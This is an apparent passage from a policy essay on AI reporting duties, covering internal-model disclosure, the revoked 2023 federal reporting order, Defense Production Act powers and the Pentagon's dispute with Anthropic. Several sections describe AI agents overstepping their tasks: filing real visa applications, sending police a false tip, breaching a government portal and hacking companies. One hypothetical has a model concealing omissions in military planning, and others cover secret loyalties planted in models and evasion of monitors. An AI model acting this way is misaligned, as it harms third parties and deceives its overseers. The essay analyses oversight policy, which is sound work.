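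The full list from Charnock and colleagues would reveal that a model had few users, but only if the model was covered. They define an internally deployed model as one used for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, evaluation and maintenance of the company's core systems. Political strategy is not among them. They reply in an appendix that a model available only to its developer will very likely also do such tasks. That is true of most models, but perhaps not of a copy that one executive keeps for herself. A rule meant to check a company's leaders should cover every model above a set level of capability, whatever the company uses it for.

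### Secrets, security and cost

Companies have reasonable objections to disclosing this much. How a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, and details of a model's origins could alert competitors to a new training run. Competitors might also shift their computing toward internal research if they learned that another company was doing so. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish only general summaries, delay some of them, and send the sensitive parts to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence. Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

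Some reported items are more sensitive than others. A precise description of a monitoring system could help a spy, or a misaligned model, get around it. Charnock and colleagues would send such details through encrypted channels of the kind auditors use. Kwon and Casper add that a government would need secure facilities and expert staff to receive them, which take time to put in place. The items most relevant to misuse by leaders are less sensitive. The number and seniority of a model's users would not help a thief much, although a list of their names might.

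Charnock and colleagues expect most of the reporting burden to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models. Later reports could reuse test results and the summaries that state laws already require, and could be short when little had changed. This seems plausible for companies of this size, but the paper contains no estimate of the staff or money needed.

None of these replies ensures that a report is true. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report, but argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later be used against them. This argument is more convincing for a company with an embarrassing safety problem than for an executive who controls what the company reports and is hiding her own conduct. Kwon and Casper mention personal liability for executives who knowingly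 misrepresent internal systems, which would suit the second case better than a fine on the company. Outside testing would also help, although an evaluator can miss a model that the company does not mention. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models.

Keeping the reports confidential addresses the objection about trade secrets, but it makes the public depend on whoever receives them. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could be open about their internal systems in return for energy supplies and security from the government. Such a deal might produce better reports, but it would also give officials and executives a shared interest in keeping it going.

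A company might use its internal model for political activity, which is often legal and might target some of the officials who read the report. Requiring the company to describe that activity would show the party in power its opponents' plans. A safer rule would require the company to report how many people use each model, how senior they are, how much computing power they use and who approved the removal of any safeguards, but not what they asked the model to do.

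## The 2023 US reporting rule and the government's power to take control of AI

Before California or New York passed their laws, the federal government briefly required AI developers to report on models still in training. The officials who received the reports had far stronger legal powers than California's emergency office. President Joe Biden created the requirement in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that also lets a president direct private industry. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary threatened to use that power against Anthropic.

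### What developers had to report

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to begin requiring information from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards for users.

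Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a provisional test. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Running at that maximum, a cluster could reach the main threshold for models in just under 12 days. At a more realistic 40%, it would need about 29 days.

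Developers had to describe their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how the weights were protected physically and digitally. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government issued testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools "to influence real or virtual events."

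A chief executive who kept a model for herself and two aides would have had to reveal more under this order than under any of the state laws. Officials would have learned of the model before training began and known who held the weights. But the order did not require companies to report who used a model or for what purpose, and its reporting section did not mention incidents.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to replace the survey with quarterly reports. Each company would disclose any qualifying training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions could cover "activities or risks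 that present concerns to U.S. national security," which might have included an executive's private project, but only if an official asked about it.

The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is roughly 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. This is a small burden for a company that can afford a training run of this size, although the estimate excludes the cost of the tests.

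### How the duty ended

The proposal was still a draft when AGORA collected it in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His 2026 order relies on a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

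A final regulation would have lasted somewhat longer, because an agency must normally publish a proposed repeal and take comments on it. A determined administration could still have repealed it, and only an act of Congress would have made the duty hard to remove.

The reporting duty was vulnerable to partisan reversal, and it was also a weak check on the official who would most need one, a president who wanted a developer's model for his own purposes. Such a president could have narrowed the duty, stopped enforcing it or quietly excused a friendly company. The order sent reports only to the executive branch, and the Defense Production Act kept them confidential unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defense.

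The underlying law was also fragile, because its main powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. If Biden's reporting duty had survived until the 2025 lapse, it would have lost its legal basis for several weeks.

The order was revoked, but while the act is in force, any president can issue a new one requiring developers to report the same information. A president can also ask different questions, for different reasons.

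### Two powers in one law

Biden relied on Title VII of the act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." Officials can inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, and anyone who willfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year. At least in law, the federal government had good means of checking whether a report was true.

The information has to serve the purposes of the act, which concern the supply of goods and services for national defense, so Commerce had to justify a safety measure as a defense measure. It gave the conventional reasons that officials needed to know whether models were reliable and secure, and whether hostile groups could use them to build weapons. But the bureau also wrote that the government "must be ready to take actions" to ensure that American companies' models were available to the defense industry,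 and that it needed to know who was building them to do so. A developer reading this in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that the government was listing models it regarded as its own assets.

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president the power to direct production. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two uses of this power. The government can require a company to fill its orders first, which it does routinely. This would give it the same product as everyone else, only sooner. It can also force a company to accept a contract, or allocate a company's goods and services on conditions the president chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little occasion to define its limits.

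For AI, Rozenshtein thinks much depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product. If officials want the same model without the developer's contractual restrictions, they can argue that only the terms of sale have changed, and the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors them. Making the company retrain the model to remove its safeguards looks much more like demanding a new product. The act does not clearly authorize such a demand, which would also raise unsettled free speech questions.

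Neither power lets the government take ownership of a company or its model weights. The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953.

### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted the company's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses," but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain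 risk, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a senior defense official described the aim more bluntly, saying that the government would force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Another official said, "we need them and we need them now."

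Amodei refused two days later. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called the two threats "inherently contradictory," since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour later. The Pentagon never invoked the Defense Production Act, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). In August the district court cited the threat to invoke it as one reason to doubt that officials truly saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

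An official can benefit from this power without using it. Before the deadline passed, Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Anthropic did not give in, but a company with less money or weaker convictions might have, and outsiders might never have heard about it.

### Does reporting lead to appropriation?

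The episode lends some weight to an argument against notification duties in general. Officials learn from the reports which company leads, where its weights are and what its models can do. They will then want the most capable model, and will demand access to it, secrecy about it or control over it. If the law lets them enforce these demands, a duty meant to restrain a small group of executives transfers their advantage to a few officials.

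Officials can usually identify the leading company without any reports. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new version before approving it for operations. One person familiar with the Pentagon's discussions told Axios that Claude appeared to be ahead of its competitors in offensive cyber work and other military applications. When Hegseth made his threat, 13 months after Trump had ended mandatory reporting, officials had learned Claude's value by using it.

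As a customer, the government knows much less about models that a company has not offered for sale, or about companies that do not sell to it. Biden's order would have revealed both, along with planned training runs. This is the information that someone overseeing AI executives most needs, and it also adds the most to what an official who wants to take control of AI already knows.

Customers also have no reason to learn where a company stores its weights or how it guards them. The location would mainly help someone planning to raid the company or copy the weights covertly, since an official acting lawfully could serve an order on the company instead. Routine reports could probably leave out exact locations and security details, which inspectors could check on site, without weakening the oversight of executives much.

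Test results are harder to report safely, because evidence that a model can break into well-defended systems warns officials of a danger and also shows them a capability they may want. Before Anthropic let anyone outside the company use its Mythos model in April 2026, it briefed senior officials in several agencies. It later gave government partners access, and the National Security Agency and NASA soon began deploying the model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government did acquire the capability after learning of it, but Anthropic offered it willingly and had much to gain from the relationship.

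The Commerce survey is the only direct test of the argument, and there is no public sign that officials used the answers to demand anyone's model, impose secrecy or take control. That is mildly reassuring, but the test lasted about a year, involved much weaker models, and took place under an administration that had presented the duty mainly as a safety measure.

The government does not seem to need reporting to take control of a company's AI, and reporting has not been shown to cause such takeovers. The risk is greatest for powerful models that a company keeps to itself. Whether a government demand for such a model would succeed depends on the law and on whether the company is prepared to resist.

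### Atomic secrets, patents and steel mills

Congress has taken control of an entire technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian commission the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly every facility that could produce it. The act abolished patents on atomic weapons and made information about building them an official secret, regardless of who discovered it. It also required inventors to report to the commission, within 60 days, any invention useful for producing fissionable material or building an atomic weapon, unless they applied for a patent instead.

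Reporting and public ownership can therefore belong to the same system, but here the reports did not cause the takeover. The government had already paid for and directed the development of the bomb, so there was little private property to take. By contrast, private companies own the leading AI models and have raised enormous sums on the expectation of selling them. The 1946 act instead suggests that Congress will accept a government monopoly when it is frightened enough. Congress loosened that monopoly in 1954 by letting companies own nuclear reactors under license.

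Routine government screening of private notifications can lead to secrecy orders, as it does under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The patent office lets defense agencies see applications that might affect national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison, while one who obeys can seek compensation.

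Just over 6,000 such orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to patent office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Officials issue about 100 new ones each year, out of roughly 600,000 applications, so the great majority of these notifications lead to no restriction. But at that rate most of the orders in force must be decades old, which suggests that officials rarely revisit secrecy decisions. Many of the orders cover inventions that the government funded. The law also applies only to patent applications, and a developer that protects its weights and methods as trade secrets may never file one.

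The courts have limited the president's power to seize private companies. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power to do so. The Defense Production Act still allowed requisition at the time, but the government conceded that it had not met the conditions and complained that the procedure was too slow for the crisis.

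Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who seized a developer's weights today would be in a weak legal position, because Congress let the requisition power lapse. The president might invoke a Selective Service Act provision that allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it is unclear whether that provision would cover an AI model.

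*Youngstown* protects a company only if the company sues. The steel companies went to court at once, but a developer colluding with officials would have no reason to. The remedy is also weaker for software, because a court that ordered the government to return a model's weights, as Truman returned the mills, could not easily be sure that the government had kept no copy.

### A single national project

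Some people think the government should take control of AI, or expect it to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that officials would leave superintelligence to a startup once they understood its military importance. He thought the labs might "voluntarily" join a project with cloud companies and the Pentagon, much as defense contractors build aircraft to government order, and did not expect the government to confiscate them. Notifications could speed up such a project by persuading officials that the technology is real, although public demonstrations might do that just as well.

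One argument for public control is security, since a government can guard weights against foreign spies better than most companies can. A single government project would also remove the commercial pressure to cut safety testing short. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and courts, inspectors general and congressional committees have long experience supervising officials. These are serious advantages for anyone mainly worried that a developer's leaders might seize power.

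Notification duties matter less if the danger comes from the government itself. Forethought argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate power. With several developers, a group that misused one model would face others with models of similar strength. A single project would remove those rivals and give whoever controlled it exclusive access to such models. Secrecy rules would also make it harder for employees to warn anyone.

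However, more projects also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 5% chance of falling under the control of people who want to seize power. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one does is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Three projects are then safer than one only if the other projects, or the public institutions they support, would stop the attempt more than about 65% of the time. People who disagree about nationalization often disagree about how often such an attempt would be stopped, or about whether a government project would be as safe as a private one. If officials could pressure all three companies at once, as Hegseth did with one, the projects would not be independent and the protection would be smaller.

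Proposals since 2025 differ on government control of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would provoke China and invite sabotage. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill that would let officials demand code and weights, would also require them to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." It comes closer than any other proposal to the sequence that critics of reporting fear, because the same department would collect the evidence and design any takeover. In its favor, the bill would send those options to Congress, which would have to decide on them openly.

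Other lawmakers want to restrict the president's existing powers. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat against Anthropic in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, arguing that Congress had passed the act to mobilize industry in emergencies. In the House, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to bar federal agencies from retaliating against AI vendors.

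A broader House bill would renew the act for five years and limit the use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That limit might have delayed Hegseth, but probably not for long, since the president declares national emergencies himself. The act's main powers were due to expire on September 30, but the administration was still announcing plans to use the act in late October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

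## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The penalty Hegseth did impose on Anthropic was a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation restricts the supplier's federal business. The dispute did not involve a notification duty, but the lawsuits that followed produced an unusually full public record of how officials penalized a frontier developer. Some of the evidence against Anthropic came from its own statements about its model.

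### Two restrictions

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good until late 2025. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Anthropic's military terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but officials told the company to drop all its usage restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. It kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language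 into every AI contract.

Amodei explained the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides were therefore mostly arguing about who would decide how Claude could be used.

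Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater." If OpenAI obtained binding limits on the same two uses, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI, but if the contract only restated existing law, OpenAI gave the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused.

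### The two designations

On February 27, Hegseth publicly declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorized this. On March 3, he made a formal determination under two rarely used laws. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier use on the public record, in September 2025.

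| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to, extract data from or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
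| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Upheld 2–1 (September 25) |

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and when its leaders questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

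Agencies with no military role, including the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services, began cutting off Claude within days. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

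### The government's argument

A supplier that can forbid a lawful use of its product has a partial veto over decisions that belong to elected officials. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders, at a December 2025 meeting, expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for any exception to its bans. Commanders would not want to depend on getting exceptions this way.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a moderate version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that courts should review national security claims and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he argued that the federal court in California gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over how the military may lawfully use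 it.

The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic could alter its model. In court, the government offered no evidence that the company could reach a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. This concern is serious because a developer's executives could plant a secret loyalty in a model, and testing might not find it. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The danger is therefore a better reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly than to exclude only one supplier.

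These arguments easily justify the Pentagon buying from another company, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, but they are much weaker grounds for also penalizing Anthropic.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on most claims on August 27. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. Michael's memo cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it, and Hegseth and Trump had attacked its rhetoric and ideology when they announced the measures. Nobody in the government had called Anthropic untrustworthy until the disagreement became public.

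The government replied that it would have acted on the contract refusal alone. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude. The government had also said it feared secret changes to the model regardless of the contract's terms, which implied that it would have acted against Anthropic even if the company had accepted those terms.

Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had to determine that no milder measure would work and explain this to Congress, but she found no sign that he had considered any. He also gave Anthropic no chance to respond first, which violated its right to due process. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

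At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### The appeals court ruling

The challenge to the other designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Trump appointed both, and at the May hearing they had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

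In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The dispute over the military operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean operate or control, which did not require bad intent. He also found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly notifying the company and then letting it contest the exclusion.

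Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but saw no sign that it had caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept expanding its relationship with the company. Officials continued to negotiate even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when he refused the contract term.

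Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and did not decide the free speech question. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a certain threat rather than a possible one. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

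The rulings conflict partly because the two laws are worded differently, with "any person" broader than "an adversary" and "manipulate" broader than "subvert," but the wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about motive. Amodei refused the term and criticized it publicly on the same day, so the timing fits either account. The years of tolerated advocacy support Katsas's view, while the complaints about the press in Michael's memo support Lin's. Lin was also reviewing broader measures, and a contract dispute explains an end to Pentagon purchases much better than it explains a ban on unrelated private business. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos while the exclusion was in force, which makes it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage.

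On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20 the court had not decided, and the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain remained in force.

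### What a developer might leave out

Several pieces of evidence used against Anthropic were the kind of information that a notification duty requires developers to disclose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and told the Pentagon by email that it was almost resolved. The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly. They also cited the question about the military operation, a remark one executive made to a software vendor, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Katsas drew on Amodei's and another Anthropic founder's descriptions of how they train Claude to follow certain principles.

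A developer with a Pentagon contract might test its model as a planning assistant in a simulated operation and find that it sometimes leaves out options it should include and hides the omission. Officials should hear about this near miss, and a fair-minded one might suspend the model until the developer fixed it. But on the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, the developer's good intentions would not matter, and its report would be direct evidence that the model could manipulate a military system. An official who already disliked the company could use the report to justify excluding it from all Pentagon work.

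A nervous developer could report that its model "underperformed on a planning task" and leave out the concealment. It could also describe the test without mentioning that a military customer uses the same model, or omit its staff's doubts about how officials were using it. These omissions would make the report less useful even if every sentence in it were true. The safest course for the developer would be to run fewer tests of this kind.

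SB 53 caps the fine for a violation at $1 million, while Anthropic feared losing billions. If the loss were $2 billion, a candid report that raised its probability by 0.05 percentage points would cost the company $1 million in expected revenue, as much as the maximum fine. The expected fine for leaving the information out would be lower, because California might not discover the omission.

However, concealment is also risky, because officials who discovered it would have a much better reason to distrust the company than anything in Michael's memo. There is also little direct evidence so far that fear has made developers less candid. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate, but these were predictions filed in support of Anthropic. After the designation, Anthropic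 still briefed officials on Mythos and disclosed its model's visa applications. Neither disclosure is a good test of whether fear reduces candor, because Anthropic had commercial reasons to discuss Mythos, and the State Department could have found the applications on its own.

Fear will probably depend on who reads the reports. Michael, whose memo justified the designation, now has a role in federal incident reporting.

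### Selective enforcement

A government could use a reporting law to punish one developer and protect another. The vague terms of SB 53's deception clause, for example, could let an official find "materially increased catastrophic risk" in a critic's incident but not in an ally's. Officials with a broad power to ask follow-up questions, as in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, could overwhelm one company with questions and ask its rival very few. An enforcer can also vary penalties by treating the same lapse across three model releases as one violation or as three.

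The Pentagon used procurement law in its dispute with Anthropic, so the case is not an example of selective enforcement of reporting duties. It shows that officials can have the motive and the means to single out a developer, and the worry that they might enforce reporting duties selectively is an inference from that, not a documented pattern. If California's Attorney General never acted on the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI, that alone would not show favoritism, but it would start to look like favoritism if the state penalized another developer for a similar lapse.

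Convincing evidence would require similar cases with different outcomes. For example, two developers might report similar break-ins after similar delays, with only the one that had criticized the governor receiving a fine. An investigator would have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as earlier violations or a more serious risk of harm. The signs that persuaded Lin would strengthen the case: a sudden change in treatment after public criticism, skipped procedures, a penalty far broader than the stated risk, and hostile statements by the officials responsible.

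Lin had those signs because Hegseth and Trump posted their reasons online and the government had to give the court its internal record. Incident reports are harder to compare because California keeps them confidential. If the state published the severity, delay and official response for each incident without naming the developer, outsiders could at least see whether similar cases had different outcomes, though not whether the developers that fared worse were critics of the government.

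### Remedies and delay

A developer that suffers retaliation can sue, but how quickly it gets relief depends heavily on which law officials use. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Seventeen days later, Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court. Exclusions under the 2018 law can be challenged only in the D.C. Circuit, which refused on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They decided the case 200 days after Anthropic filed it.

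Asking the Pentagon to reconsider was no quicker. Anthropic did so on April 17, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that officials reaffirmed the designation in early June and that Anthropic complained they had been slow to tell it. Anthropic had the resources to wait and to litigate in two courts. A smaller developer might instead leave anything an official could use out of its next report.

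Favoritism is even harder to challenge than punishment. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. If officials excused a friendly developer from its reporting duties, that developer would have no reason to complain, and its competitors probably couldn't force the agency to act.

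## The White House task force that receives incident reports

Michael's role in federal incident reporting grew out of Anthropic's disclosures on October 9, 2026, about unintended actions its models had taken during testing. The company had told one model to fill out a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed applications there in May and August. In July a model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. He does not say when the company discovered the visa applications.

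The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed what had happened, and the company then probably took no more than two weeks to tell the police. A duty to disclose immediately would have shortened only that last step.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two other cases in which such a duty would have made more difference. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

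### A demand with no statute behind it

Only five days before Anthropic's disclosure, President Trump had named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that would handle such reports. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its other leaders are Michael, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has no budget or statutory authority.

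In its first action, the task force told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman said in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the visa applications prompted this action. The task force's leaders added that delayed notification "will not be tolerated," but did not name a penalty.

On October 15 the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They put Michael in charge of building a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar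 problems. In mid-November he was still working on the protocols with the companies, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent.

No federal law clearly requires such reports, so the task force's demand carries weight because of the powers its leaders hold in their other jobs. Ferguson can investigate and sue, and the Pentagon can stop buying a company's models or take much harsher action, as it did against Anthropic. Those other jobs also create the leaders' conflicts of interest.

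### Control incidents and near misses

The day after the task force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents.

According to Hoefer's account of the guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent's "uninstructed actions" seriously undermine the rules or safeguards its operator relies on to keep it within its task and under human supervision, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A cybersecurity incident is one in which a computer system or its information is the target, and an event can be both kinds of incident. Misbehavior caused by an outsider, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads, does not count as a control incident,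 although Michael's system is meant to cover jailbreaks as well.

The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This would probably include a case where a model obtained a password to another company's network but lost its connection before using it.

This definition is much better than California's because the Hugging Face breach, which fell outside SB 53, would almost certainly count as a control incident. Under the guidance, companies should also do far more than submit the short statement that SB 53 requires. They should preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, look for root causes and write an after-action report. They should also strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

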